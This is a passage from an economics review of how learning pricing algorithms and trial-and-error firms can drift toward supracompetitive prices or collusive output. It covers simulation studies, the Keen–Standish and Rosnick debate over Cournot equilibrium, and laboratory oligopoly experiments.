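Shared timing alone does not create the bias, because sellers must also tend to move in the same direction. If two sellers experiment in the same hour but each tosses its own coin to decide whether to go up or down, the covariance of their test changes is zero. A sales event gives sellers a common direction, and a common reset may too. Shared time slots do so only if sellers tend to test the same kind of change, for instance if they all try a discount during the slot and charge their normal price outside it.

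Light and Wang's model of a shared repricing service assumes that clients' price experiments tend to move in the same direction. In each period the service is in one of two states, and each client is more likely to post its test price in one of them. If the two states are equally common and the chance of posting the test price is 75 per cent in one and 25 per cent in the other, the conjecture is 0.25. That would raise the price in the example market from 0.67 to 0.73, about a fifth of the way to the monopoly price. Light and Wang leave it to future empirical work to measure how strongly real sellers' experiments are correlated.

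Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, varied the correlation between two sellers' prices in simulations by changing how noisy profits were. Both sellers used the same kind of bandit algorithm, which tries prices from a fixed menu and increasingly favours those that have earned the most. Neither algorithm took account of the rival's price. The one-shot equilibrium price was 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. When profits were very noisy, prices settled at about 0.40, and the two sellers ended within one cent of each other in only 3 per cent of the simulations. When there was little noise, prices settled at about 0.80, and the sellers ended within one cent of each other in 69 per cent of the simulations.

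Two further tests support the view that correlation was responsible. Prices stayed at the one-shot level when Hansen and his co-authors used an algorithm that explored at random, and were at the monopoly level when they made one seller copy the other's price in real time. Both results held whatever the noise. In this study, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's, the correlation came from the algorithms themselves.

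### When the first prices decide the last

Many pricing systems estimate demand from whatever past prices are available and charge the price that looks best, without continuing to experiment. Revenue managers have sometimes defended models that omit competitors by arguing that data from a competitive market already reflect competition. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined that defence for two sellers that each estimate demand from their own prices and sales. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand, prices can converge to the one-shot equilibrium, the cooperative solution, or one of many other points that depend on the initial conditions.

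Three periods are enough to see how the starting prices can become permanent. In the example market, suppose the sellers begin with these prices:

| Period | Seller 1 price | Seller 2 price | Seller 1 sales | Seller 2 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 onwards | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The line of best fit through either seller's first three observations is 1.2 − 0.75p, which implies that the most profitable price is 0.80. At that price, each seller expects to sell 0.60 units and does, so neither changes its estimate and both keep charging 0.80. The true slope is −1, and a seller that cut its price to 0.70 while the other stayed at 0.80 would earn 0.49 instead of 0.48. Neither discovers this because neither tries another price. In this market, the estimated slope depends entirely on how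 the prices happened to vary together in the first three periods.

Baek and colleagues object that histories of this kind show which prices can last, not which ones will arise. By their account, Cooper and his co-authors construct a short history for each target price that keeps the market there, and the histories for supracompetitive prices require initial prices that are already positively correlated. Baek and colleagues therefore have their own sellers set prices independently at random at first, then follow the same routine of estimating demand and charging the best price. Prices still often end up well above the one-shot equilibrium, even though the initial prices are unrelated.

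Sellers who start on the same side of the equilibrium soon move in the same direction. Suppose both start with prices close to 0.50. Their first estimates are about right because their prices initially varied independently, and each finds that the best reply to 0.50 is 0.625. Both raise their prices, so each seller's records now include a price rise that its rival made too. A line through the points before and after that rise has a slope of −½, and the most profitable price along it is 1. As observations from the higher prices accumulate, they outweigh the small early variation, and the estimated slope moves from −1 towards −½.

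Baek and colleagues worked out the long-run result of this when sellers begin with the same average price and experiment very little. If the starting average is below the one-shot price or above the monopoly price, prices move to the monopoly level, provided the sellers' price range allows it. If it lies between the two, prices stay at the starting average. In a duopoly with unequal starting averages, long-run prices are certain to be supracompetitive if both sellers begin above, or both begin below, their best reply to the other's average price. At least a quarter of the possible starting pairs meet this condition.

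Near the boundaries, chance affects where prices settle. In 2,500 simulated runs with both starting averages at 0.66, just below the one-shot price, roughly a quarter stayed near that price and the rest moved close to the monopoly price. Outcomes were closer to the one-shot equilibrium when initial prices varied more, because each seller had more evidence about its own effect on demand. Prices also rose above the one-shot level in simulations that Baek and colleagues fitted to the Greater Boston rental market, where products and customers differed and demand was not linear.

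These results are compatible with Light and Wang's if we consider whether the experiments continue. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, found that sellers who ignore their rivals' prices reach the one-shot equilibrium if they keep exploring enough, but can reach any of a continuum of outcomes if they do not. A brief period of independent experiments provides a fixed amount of good evidence, which the data from later aligned moves can outweigh, while continued independent experiments keep adding to it.

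In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) also study firms that ignore competition in their demand models. The abstract, printed in Singapore Management University's *Operations Management Summer Camp 2026* (2026), contrasts the stabilising effect of learning about demand with the destabilising effect of using the wrong model. Baek and colleagues report that prices converge to the one-shot equilibrium if the stabilising effect is strong enough. Lin and Sarıtaç identify three ways in which prices can end up higher without collusion. First, experiments may be correlated, or shocks may hit the whole market at once. Second, the firms may affect each other too strongly or experiment too little, which makes the process unstable. Third, unlike in the other cases, one firm may understand what is happening and use its better information and timing to deliberately lead its rival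 to underestimate how sensitive customers are to price.

### Correlation supplied from outside, and alignment that the rule creates

In Light and Wang's model, the correlation between the sellers' probes comes from outside the learning procedure, which does not restore it once it is lost. If the sellers start to randomise independently, the conjecture falls to zero and the procedure takes them to the one-shot equilibrium.

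The win-continue, lose-reverse rule brings firms back together. When duopolists move in opposite directions, the firm that cut output reverses and joins its rival in raising it. Huck and colleagues therefore distinguish their result from Hicks's model, since the theory of conjectural variations assumes a conjecture of +1, whereas the learning process produces the same condition without assuming it. Baek and colleagues' sellers also align because of how they learn, but their alignment depends on where they start and on the early experiments ending.

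How much alignment survives when firms make errors? Suppose all the firms in a large industry would move in the same direction under the rule, but each independently does the opposite with probability ε. The average movement of one firm that accompanies a one-unit movement of another is then

r = (1 − 2ε)².

In Standish and Keen's market, competitive output is 5,000 units, so the output formula for a very large number of firms becomes 5,000/(1 + r). When the error probability is 10 per cent, r is 0.64 and output is 3,049 units, matching the step-by-step calculation in the previous section. The two methods also agree at 5 and 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, the formula gives 3,676 units, well below the 4,112 from the step-by-step calculation, because errors then also shorten the periods in which most firms cut output together.

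## Whether the result refutes Cournot, and whether a firm gains by leaving the rule

Firms that follow the win-continue, lose-reverse rule move away from Cournot output, even though no firm can gain there by changing its output alone. Steve Keen and Russell Standish concluded that Cournot's theory is wrong about how profit-seeking firms behave. Their critics replied that the theory is about what a firm gains when it alone changes output, which the simulations do not test. If a firm could earn more by abandoning the rule while the others kept following it, firms might not follow it for long.

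### Maximising profit with respect to industry output

Keen and Standish start from George Stigler's 1957 point that, if demand slopes downwards, an extra unit lowers the market price by the same amount whoever produces it. The textbook assumption that a small firm in perfect competition has no effect on the price is therefore strictly false. Cournot's model does not need this assumption, as Keen and Standish acknowledge, because a Cournot firm takes into account the fall in price on the units it sells.

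They have a different objection to Cournot. Since a firm's profit depends on every firm's output, they argue that it makes no sense to look for the most profitable output while holding the rivals' outputs fixed. They compare this to rowing towards a destination while ignoring the wind and tides. In their view, each firm's profit should be at its maximum with respect to the output of the whole industry:

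dπᵢ/dQ = 0.

From this they derive

P + nqᵢP′ − MC = 0,

where P′ is the slope of inverse demand and MC is the firm's marginal cost. If the firms are equal, nqᵢ is total output and this is a monopolist's condition. In the duopoly with P = 120 − Q and no costs, it gives 30 units each.

A firm that follows this condition stops expanding while another unit would still add to its profit. When each firm produces 30 units, one more unit sells for about 60 and lowers the revenue on the firm's other units by about 30, so the firm forgoes a gain of about 30. With n firms, the forgone gain is (n − 1)/n of the margin between price and marginal cost. If a hundred firms shared the monopoly output of 60 units, each would forgo 59.4 per extra unit, almost the whole price.

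Keen and Standish also let firms choose how strongly to react to changes in each other's output, and found that not reacting was the most profitable choice. They therefore described Cournot firms as the ones that react. But in the usual theory of conjectural variations, Cournot output results when each firm expects its rivals not to react.

### Anglin's objection and the repaired derivation

Anglin (2008), in *On the proper behavior of atoms*, argued that Keen and Standish computed derivatives incorrectly and so confused a single firm with all the firms together. He added that economists had considered Keen and Standish's alternative about twenty years earlier and found it unsatisfactory.

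The disputed derivative was dqᵢ/dQ, the change in one firm's output that accompanies a one-unit change in industry output. Keen and Standish had in effect set it to 1 for every firm. But the firms' changes must add up to the industry's change, so in a duopoly the two derivatives cannot both be 1. Standish and Keen conceded this and withdrew their argument about reactions. They rejected Anglin's other suggestion, that their result depended on whether a firm changes its output by 1 unit or 100, because derivatives describe arbitrarily small changes.

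Their repair replaces the 1 with a share θᵢ for each firm, and the shares add up to 1. The condition becomes

θᵢ(P − MC) + qᵢP′ = 0.

If all firms change output equally, θᵢ is 1/n, and the original condition is the corrected one multiplied by n, so the mistake does not change where the expression equals zero. With constant marginal cost, adding up the corrected conditions gives monopoly output for any set of shares.

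The result depends on setting θᵢ to 1/n, which assumes that all the firms change output whenever one does. If firm i changes its output alone, industry output changes by the same amount, so θᵢ is 1 and the condition becomes P − MC + qᵢP′ = 0, which is Cournot's. Both theories use the same profit function and differ only in what they assume the other firms do. Keen and Standish's condition gives the point at which a joint change in output stops raising profits, not the output that is best for a single firm.

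Standish and Keen accept that their condition is vulnerable to a single firm "stealing" market share, but they argue that the other firms will react and cancel its gain. Whether this happens depends on how those firms adjust their output.

### Stable outputs and profitable deviations

Rosnick (2015), in *Toward an Understanding of Keen and Standish's Theory of the Firm*, objected that Keen and Standish misstated the textbook assumptions and did not explain what drove their simulations. He developed the criticism on his blog, Mastodon Cancel Infinity (2015), where he distinguished two kinds of stability. Outputs are dynamically stable if the firms' adjustment rules bring them back after a small disturbance. The rules themselves are strategically stable if no firm would profit from using a different one.

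His example is a duopoly in which both firms adjust gradually and count only the effects of their own changes. With P = 120 − Q and no costs, they converge to 40 units each and earn 1,600 each. But if firm 1 fixes its output at 60 instead, firm 2 adjusts to 30, the price settles at 30 and firm 1 earns 1,800. Firm 1 is then a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to an output and lets its rival adapt. So even rules that reliably lead to Cournot output can give a firm a reason to switch. If both firms fix their output at 40, neither can earn more in any period by changing its own output.

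The tables of profit changes that Standish and Keen published in 2004 show the same distinction. They called monopoly output stable and Cournot output unstable because they counted a pair of output changes as viable only if both firms gained. Under Cournot's test, output is stable if neither firm can gain by changing its own output alone. In Standish and Keen's market, monopoly output fails this test because a firm that adds one unit gains about 12.5, while its rival loses about the same. Cournot output passes because a firm that moves alone loses.

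In *Response to David Rosnick*, Standish and Keen (2015) answered that if one firm departs from the joint output, the others follow, so its advantage does not last. They offered equations for this adjustment, which Rosnick interpreted to mean that a firm expands when its profit is above a benchmark and contracts when it is below. On that reading, two firms producing 31 and 29 units would earn 1,860 and 1,740 against a benchmark of 1,800, and their outputs would move further apart until one firm had the whole market. The win-continue, lose-reverse rule narrows such gaps, so on that reading the equations do not describe the simulations.

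Rosnick had also proposed a firm that sometimes departs from the rule. Standish and Keen granted that such a firm could benefit at the others' expense, but denied that it would be rational, because a rational firm acts at random only when it is indifferent between its options. Rosnick replied that they had conceded the whole critique. If a better strategy exists, a profit-maximising firm has to use it, and a better strategy need not involve chance. He added that nobody can prove a strategy optimal without saying how the firm weighs profits in different periods, which Standish and Keen never did.

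Rosnick is right about the equilibrium. The simulations are evidence against Cournot output as a forecast for firms that know very little and all adjust at once, but they do not show that Cournot misidentified the outputs at which no firm gains by changing its output alone. If rivals' reactions sustain monopoly output, the explanation is the standard one from repeated games, as Rosnick also remarks. That explanation requires the reactions to cost a deviating firm more than it gained.

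### What a firm earns by leaving the rule

In the duopoly, a firm that expands from 30 to 45 units while its rival stays at 30 raises its profit from 1,800 to 2,025 for that period. A rival playing a grim trigger strategy would respond by expanding permanently, but a rival following the win-continue, lose-reverse rule only adjusts its output in search of higher profit.

If firm 1 stays at 45 units, firm 2 reaches its best reply of 37 or 38 units within about ten periods. Firm 1's profit then falls to about 1,690, so a patient firm would not stay at 45, but it can return to the rule. In the table, firm 1 deviates just after both firms have stepped up from 29 units. It produces 45 units for seven periods and then resumes the rule, beginning with a cut.

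| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 45 | 31 | 44 | 1,980 | 1,364 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| 7 | 45 | 35 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 9 | 45 | 37 | 38 | 1,710 | 1,406 |
| 12 | 42 | 34 | 44 | 1,848 | 1,496 |
| 15 | 39 | 31 | 50 | 1,950 | 1,550 |
| 19 | 35 | 27 | 58 | 2,030 | 1,566 |

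Over the 19 periods, firm 1 earns 1,915 more than it would have at 1,800 per period, and firm 2 earns 6,450 less. Firm 1 falls below 1,800 in only three periods. Once it resumes the rule, both firms cut output together, and firm 1 benefits more because it has the larger share. Total output returns towards the monopoly level, as Standish and Keen argue, but firm 1 still gains from deviating. It could deviate again once the shares had evened out.

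A firm that keeps its output fixed can do no better than the Stackelberg leader's 60 units. Firm 2 then stays at about 30 units and the price is 30. Firm 1 earns 1,800, the same as before, while firm 2's profit halves to 900. With straight-line demand and constant, equal costs, a leader always earns half the monopoly profit, so firm 1 has to vary its output to gain in the long run.

If firm 1 leaves the rule, it can do much better when it knows the demand curve and knows that firm 2 follows the rule. Firm 2 keeps cutting output as long as its profit rises, even if firm 1 caused the rise. Firm 1 can therefore contract when firm 2 contracts, and expand when firm 2 expands so that firm 2's increase looks like a mistake.

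| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit | Firm 2's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | up |
| 1 | 60 | 31 | 29 | 1,740 | 899 | down |
| 2 | 55 | 30 | 35 | 1,925 | 1,050 | down |
| 3 | 55 | 29 | 36 | 1,980 | 1,044 | up |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 | down |
| 5 | 55 | 29 | 36 | 1,980 | 1,044 | down |
| 6 | 55 | 28 | 37 | 2,035 | 1,036 | up |
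| 7 | 60 | 29 | 31 | 1,860 | 899 | down |
| 61 | 60 | 11 | 49 | 2,940 | 539 | down |

Firm 2's output falls by one unit every three periods, and after period 1 firm 1 never earns less than 1,800. From period 61, firm 1 can keep firm 2's output between 9 and 11 units by repeatedly producing 55 units for three periods and then 60 for one. Firm 1 then earns an average of 3,018 per period, and firm 2 earns an average of 536.

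In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), people played 40 rounds of a duopoly against computers programmed with various learning rules. The trial-and-error program changed output by four units at a time and went the wrong way with 20 per cent probability. The participants quickly learned to exploit it, usually by acting as Stackelberg leaders, and some found more profitable methods.

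The win-continue, lose-reverse rule is therefore not a best reply to itself. This matters less for the firms the rule was meant to describe, which don't know the demand curve or that they have a rival. A firm with better information seems less likely to keep to the rule.

### Firms that pursue the industry's profit

Kimbrough and Murphy tested whether their Probe and Adjust firms could do better by judging their decisions by something other than their own profit. They used the same market as before (P = 400 − 2Q, with no costs), where two firms earn 10,000 each if they split the monopoly output of 100 units and 8,889 each at Cournot output.

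When both firms tried to raise the industry's profit, total output averaged 100.1 units, but this policy doesn't determine how the firms divide that output. In one simulation the firms started at 60 and 40 units and were still earning about 11,500 and 8,500 after 1,500 periods. By period 13,500 they were producing about 55 and 45 units.

An industry-minded firm fares badly against one that pursues its own profit. If the industry-minded firm produces q units, its rival's best reply is 100 − q/2, which makes the total 100 + q/2. This exceeds monopoly output whenever q is positive, so the industry-minded firm cuts back and its rival expands. In the simulations, this continued until the industry-minded firm had left the market and its rival was earning the whole monopoly profit.

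Kimbrough and Murphy also tried a mixture, in which a firm gives a weight w to the average profit of all firms and 1 − w to its own. If both duopolists use the same weight, output should settle at

Q = 200(2 − w)/(3 − w).

This gives 131.0 units for w = 0.1 and 120 for w = 0.5, and the simulations produced 131.3 and 120.8. Both firms earn more than at Cournot output, but either can gain by putting less weight on industry profit. Against a rival with a weight of 0.5, a firm that pursued only its own profit earned 11,025, while the rival earned 7,380. Even a firm that lowered its weight only from 0.5 to 0.4 earned 9,741, against the rival's 9,069.

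The most successful policy was to pursue industry profit while defending market share. At the end of each epoch, the firm adds a small allowance to its average output and compares the total with the average output per firm. If the total is below that average, the firm expands. Otherwise it does whatever raises industry profit. The table gives the average profit of the firm whose policy labels the row.

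| | Rival pursues own profit | Rival defends its share |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pursues own profit | 8,874 | 8,979 |
| Firm defends its share | 8,807 | 9,993 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back is a mistake whatever the rival does, but here a firm does best to match its rival, pursuing its own profit if the rival does and defending its share if the rival does that. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Kimbrough and Murphy warn that players may settle for the hare because it is safer, and they cite experiments in which people did. But defending its share costs a firm only 67 if the rival does not reciprocate and gains it 1,014 if the rival does, so it pays on average if the chance that the rival will defend its share is above about 6 per cent.

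A share-defending firm matches its rival's expansion, but this did not restrain rivals that pursued their own profit. Total output in those contests averaged 133.0 units, almost exactly the Cournot level. The likely reason is that an own-profit firm compares its upward and downward probes within an epoch, while its rival responds only when it next adjusts its base output. The firm therefore never connects its own expansion with the response. A firm that looked further ahead would find that expanding beyond 50 units brings only a matching increase from its rival and a lower price.

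The policy requires more information than trial and error because the firm has to know the industry's output and profit. It also works less well with more firms. In a market with P = 100 − Q and a unit cost of 1, the collusion index fell from 0.98 with two share-defending firms to 0.83 with ten. Large cost differences can remove a firm's incentive to take part. When the two firms' unit costs were 10 and 50, the low-cost firm earned 9,612 if both defended their shares and 10,069 if both pursued their own profit. With unit costs of 10 and 20, both firms gained from defending their shares.

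Kimbrough and Murphy do not suggest that firms use this policy. They point out that if each firm believed it deserved 5 per cent more than the average, the firms would fight for market share until they all made losses.

### Sellers that choose whether to model their rivals

A firm might also abandon trial and error just by accounting for its rivals when it estimates demand. Wu and Zeevi examine that choice for sellers that set prices. In their model, demand is linear and varies at random. Each seller estimates its demand curve from past sales, calculates the best price, and adds a random change independent of the other sellers' changes. An "oblivious" seller uses only its own past prices in the estimate, while an "informed" seller also includes its rivals' prices and predicts their next prices from their past averages.

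When two oblivious sellers reduce their experiments over time, their average prices settle at a level that depends on chance. The bias in each seller's estimate depends on r, here calculated from prices instead of outputs. The long-run conditions give two equations for four unknowns (the two prices and the two values of r), so many pairs of prices satisfy them. In simulations where both sellers explored equally, most runs ended above the one-shot equilibrium price, but when one seller explored much more than the other, the runs clustered around that price.

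Unequal exploration has this effect because the denominator of a seller's r is the variance of its own price. If its price varies far more than its rival's, r is close to zero, so the seller estimates its demand correctly and charges its best reply. The other seller's estimate generally remains biased, and its cumulative loss relative to always charging the best reply grows in proportion to time. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller would therefore try to explore more than the other, until both made random price changes of constant size indefinitely.

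With such persistent exploration, prices converge to the one-shot equilibrium, apart from the changes firms make to experiment. The theorem requires exploration to be strong relative to the effect of rivals' prices. This condition is stricter than necessary, since prices also converged in simulations that violated it by a factor of ten or more.

Permanent experiments cost sellers money, and this cost determines the outcome of the game in which they choose whether to model their rivals. Informed sellers can let their experiments shrink. The table compares a seller's long-run revenue with its revenue in the one-shot equilibrium.

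| | Rival is oblivious | Rival is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is oblivious | Below | Below |
| Seller is informed | Equal | Equal |

Modelling the rival is therefore the dominant choice, better whatever the rival does, and in the only equilibrium both sellers do it. The advantage can be small. In one market that Wu and Zeevi simulate, a seller facing sales of 2.5 − p + 0.4p′ earns 2.44 per period at the one-shot price of 1.56. If it charged 0.1 above or below that price at random every period, it would lose 0.01 per period on average, or 0.4 per cent of its revenue.

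The entry for two oblivious sellers also depends on the prediction that they will explore persistently. If they explored weakly and equally, they would often earn more than at the one-shot equilibrium. The argument that this arrangement will break down relies on measuring each seller's loss against its best reply to the prices its rival actually charged. A seller can reduce this loss while its revenue falls, because its rival's price falls too. Wu and Zeevi leave for future work how much sellers would choose to explore. They show that sellers who ignore their rivals cannot rely on reaching high prices, though they may still reach them.

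The explanation of the bias also applies to firms that adjust output. A firm that included its rival's output in its estimates would stop attributing the rival's effect on the price to itself. If both duopolists did so and then moved gradually towards their best replies, they would approach Cournot output. The convergence results do not carry over to the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, because firms that follow it compare only two profit figures, make no independent experiments, and return to moving in the same direction after moving in opposite ones.

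The payoffs in Wu and Zeevi's pricing game do not carry over to the output game either. A seller that raises its price gives its rival a reason to raise its price too, whereas a firm that expands output gives its rival a reason to cut back. A firm that commits to a large output can therefore gain profit at its rival's expense. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers also take their rivals' predicted prices as given and never try to influence them. In the output duopoly, a firm that knew its rival followed the rule could earn 3,018 by steering that rival, almost twice the Cournot profit of 1,600. Buyers would benefit little if the firm left the rule, since total output would average about 66 units, much closer to the monopoly level of 60 than to the Cournot level of 80.

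## What people do in laboratory markets

The firms discussed so far follow the win-continue, lose-reverse rule by assumption. People in laboratory markets can adjust output however they like, so experiments can show whether they follow the rule and whether their markets drift to monopoly output. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) had groups of four people choose outputs for 40 periods and varied what participants knew about the market and each other. The rule predicted the direction of about 80 per cent of their choices, yet total output stayed far from the collusive level.

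These findings are compatible, partly because an error rate of 20 per cent is high. If four firms face the demand curve P = 100 − Q, with a cost of 1 per unit, and each goes against the rule one time in five, the alignment formula given earlier gives an r of 0.36 and total output of about 65 units. That is only halfway from Cournot output (79.2) to monopoly output (49.5). The 80 per cent figure also does not account for the size of the changes. If the sizes had a standard deviation equal to their average, r would halve and output would rise to about 71 units.

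The participants may not have been using the rule, since a firm moving toward its best reply can make the same changes in output. Suppose firm 2 in the duopoly with P = 120 − Q stays at 40 units, and firm 1 moves from 30 to 35 on its way to its best reply of 40. Firm 1's profit rises from 1,500 to 1,575 and it continues to 40, as the rule prescribes, but the market ends at Cournot output.

Friedman and colleagues found that this resemblance can mislead a statistical test. They simulated duopolists that chose at random in 5 per cent of periods and played their best reply in the rest. They then fitted a model of output changes that allowed for the win-continue, lose-reverse rule but left out best reply. According to the model, these firms followed the rule in steps of 0.18 units. When the simulated firms did follow the rule, in steps of 0.10, the estimate was 0.11.

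### Two to five firms in short experiments

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler varied the number of firms from two to five. The participants knew the demand curve and their costs, and played for 25 periods. The table shows the results as values of the collusion index, calculated from the experiment's straight-line demand curve.

| Number of firms | Output relative to Cournot output | Collusion index |
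|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.02 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 1.07 | −0.18 |

Only the duopolies were clearly collusive on average, and their output was little more than a third of the way to the monopoly level. In simulations, firms that follow the trial-and-error rule tend towards the same total output however many firms there are, so these results suggest that the rule does not fully describe what people do.

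*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) reviews other experiments without communication that show a similar pattern. Roux and Thöni replicated the difference between two and four firms. Fonseca and his co-authors found that output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again when it fell to two. Waichman and his co-authors found collusion more often in duopolies than in markets with three firms, though the difference was not statistically significant when participants were managers.

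### Twelve hundred periods

To test whether the results would change if people had more time to learn, Friedman and colleagues shortened each period to four seconds, which let them run 1,200 periods in under two hours. Their 72 participants, students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played in groups of two or three and changed partners after every 400 periods. They knew that profits depended on everyone's output and that this relationship stayed the same throughout, but they did not know the demand curve or their costs. After each period they saw what every firm in their market had produced and earned.

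Buyers spent the same total sum whatever the price, so joint profit was highest at the lowest output the experiment allowed, 0.1 units per firm. With two firms, Cournot output was 3 units per firm and competitive output was 6. With three firms, Cournot output was 2.67 units per firm and competitive output was 4.

| Periods | Two firms, median output | Two firms, mean output | Three firms, median output | Three firms, mean output |
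|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4.54 | 4.22 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| 1–400 | 3.17 | 2.95 | 3.11 | 2.80 |
| 401–800 | 0.57 | 1.54 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 1.34 | 2.08 | 2.01 |

Within 25 periods, median output was closer to the competitive level than to the Cournot level, as in earlier experiments. It then began to fall, and in the duopolies it kept falling past the Cournot level. Output seems to have depended on the number of repetitions rather than on thinking time, since the first 50 periods took just over three minutes, while similar experiments had needed more than an hour for 50 periods.

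By the last block, the median duopolist was almost at monopoly output, with a collusion index of 0.94. The index was only 0.57 by the mean, because some pairs still produced much more. In the three-firm markets, the index was about 0.23 by the median and 0.26 by the mean, although one group colluded perfectly in the last block. Friedman and colleagues describe these markets as deep in collusive territory, which seems too strong.

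The pairs colluded despite a strong temptation to expand. If both firms produced 0.1 units, each earned 69 points, but either could have earned 109 by expanding to about 1 unit while the other stayed at 0.1. In the duopoly with straight-line demand, the best deviation raises profit by only an eighth.

### From imitation to matching

Friedman and colleagues estimated how much participants' changes in output followed each of three rules. Under imitation, a firm moves towards the highest output in the market, which is the most profitable as long as the price is above cost. Under matching, it moves towards its rivals' average output, whatever they earned. The third rule is win-continue, lose-reverse. In the table, the figures for imitation and matching are roughly the fraction of the gap to the target output that a firm closed in one period, and those for the third rule are steps in units of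 output.

| Rule | Two firms, first 50 periods | Two firms, last 50 periods | Three firms, first 50 periods | Three firms, last 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Matching | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Win-continue, lose-reverse | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Participants thus switched from imitation to matching, and they appear to have followed the win-continue, lose-reverse rule to some extent throughout. With three firms, the late estimate for that rule depended on which periods were chosen. With two firms, the late estimate was 0.18, the same as for simulated best-reply players, so the estimate alone cannot show that people followed the rule.

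Friedman and colleagues had other reasons for ruling out best reply. Participants' outputs were seldom close to it at any stage. After some sessions, participants took a quiz that paid 50 cents per correct answer. All 12 who had played in duopolies knew that a firm could gain by expanding output from a collusive outcome. But when asked what to produce against a rival at Cournot output, all 12 chose the competitive output, even though the Cournot output would have earned more.

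Friedman and colleagues then simulated firms that combined the three rules in the estimated proportions and sometimes chose at random. With the estimates from the last 50 periods, the median output was 0.37 units in duopolies and 2.06 with three firms, close to the observed 0.28 and 2.08. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose a different rate of random choice for each market size, 2 and 10 per cent, to reproduce the data.

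### How matching punishes a deviation

Matching keeps the firms' outputs close together but doesn't favor any particular level. If two firms both produce 40 units and only match each other, they stay at 40. The win-continue, lose-reverse rule leads them to lower output, because joint cuts raise the profits of firms that already move together.

Once output is low, matching also discourages a firm from expanding. In the duopoly with P = 120 − Q and no costs, suppose firm 2 always copies firm 1's last output, and firm 1 expands from 30 to 45 units for one period and then returns to 30.

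| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 1,350 | 2,025 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Firm 1 gains 225 from deviating and then loses 450. Against a rival that followed only the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, a similar deviation earned it an extra 1,915 over 19 periods.

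If firm 1 expands by d units for one period, it earns an extra 30d − d² and then loses 30d when the rival responds, for a net loss of d². The net loss is the same if the rival closes only a third of the gap each period, as the participants roughly did, because the punishment is weaker but lasts longer. A firm that cares little about later periods would still expand. Small expansions cost almost nothing, since a firm that expands by one unit gains 29 and loses 30.

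The participants' behaviour fits this account. When one participant defected from a collusive outcome, the market almost always went through a phase when everyone earned less than at Cournot output before collusion resumed. Friedman and colleagues call this punishment and forgiveness. In duopolies, the average collusive spell lengthened from 24 periods in the first block to 174 in the last, and the average time away from collusion after a defection fell from 68 periods to 14. With three firms, spells also lengthened, from 3 periods to 67, but the time away did not shrink and was still 90 periods in the last block.

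Collusion also collapsed in the last few periods of a block, when there was little time left to retaliate. This suggests that the participants cared about future responses, unlike the myopic firms in the theorem. In some markets, collusion began when one person cut output alone, apparently to show the others that profits could be higher. A firm that followed the win-continue, lose-reverse rule would have reversed such a cut as soon as its profit fell.

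### When people can see what they could have earned

If people collude because they can't work out their best reply, showing it to them should make markets more competitive. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea tested this in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, with 36 pairs in Berlin who played for 600 periods of eight seconds. The game was a contest rather than a market, but it had the same range of choices as Friedman and colleagues' duopoly. Choices ran from 0.1, the most cooperative, to 6, the most competitive, and the one-shot equilibrium was 3.

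All participants saw both players' choices and earnings after each period. Half the pairs also saw a curve showing what they would have earned from every other choice.

| Periods | Average choice without the curve | Average choice with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
| 26–300 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| 301–600 | 1.23 | 2.62 |

Pairs without the curve competed harder at first but cooperated much more in the end. In the last 300 periods their median earnings were €9.56, against €6.01 for pairs with the curve. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea explain that people soon abandon imitation because it earns so little, but keep using best reply because it works well enough.

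After the first 25 periods, participants without the curve were about 11 percentage points more likely to raise their choice when doing so followed the win-continue, lose-reverse rule. This effect is real but small, since always following the rule would produce a difference of 100 points. Among participants with the curve, the effect was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two groups.

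The result helps explain why people who knew their profit functions in the short experiments stayed close to Cournot output. It also limits where to expect the drift, because the drift was strongest when people knew little about demand but could see exactly what their rivals did. Firms that could not see their rivals' output could still follow the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, but they could not match that output.

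### Four firms over a long horizon

In *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the 1,200-period experiment in Heidelberg with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets. They used the demand curve P = 100 − Q and a cost of 1 per unit, and kept each group together throughout, which should have made collusion easier. Participants learned that the price fell as total output rose, but not by how much. As in Santa Cruz, they saw everyone's outputs and profits.

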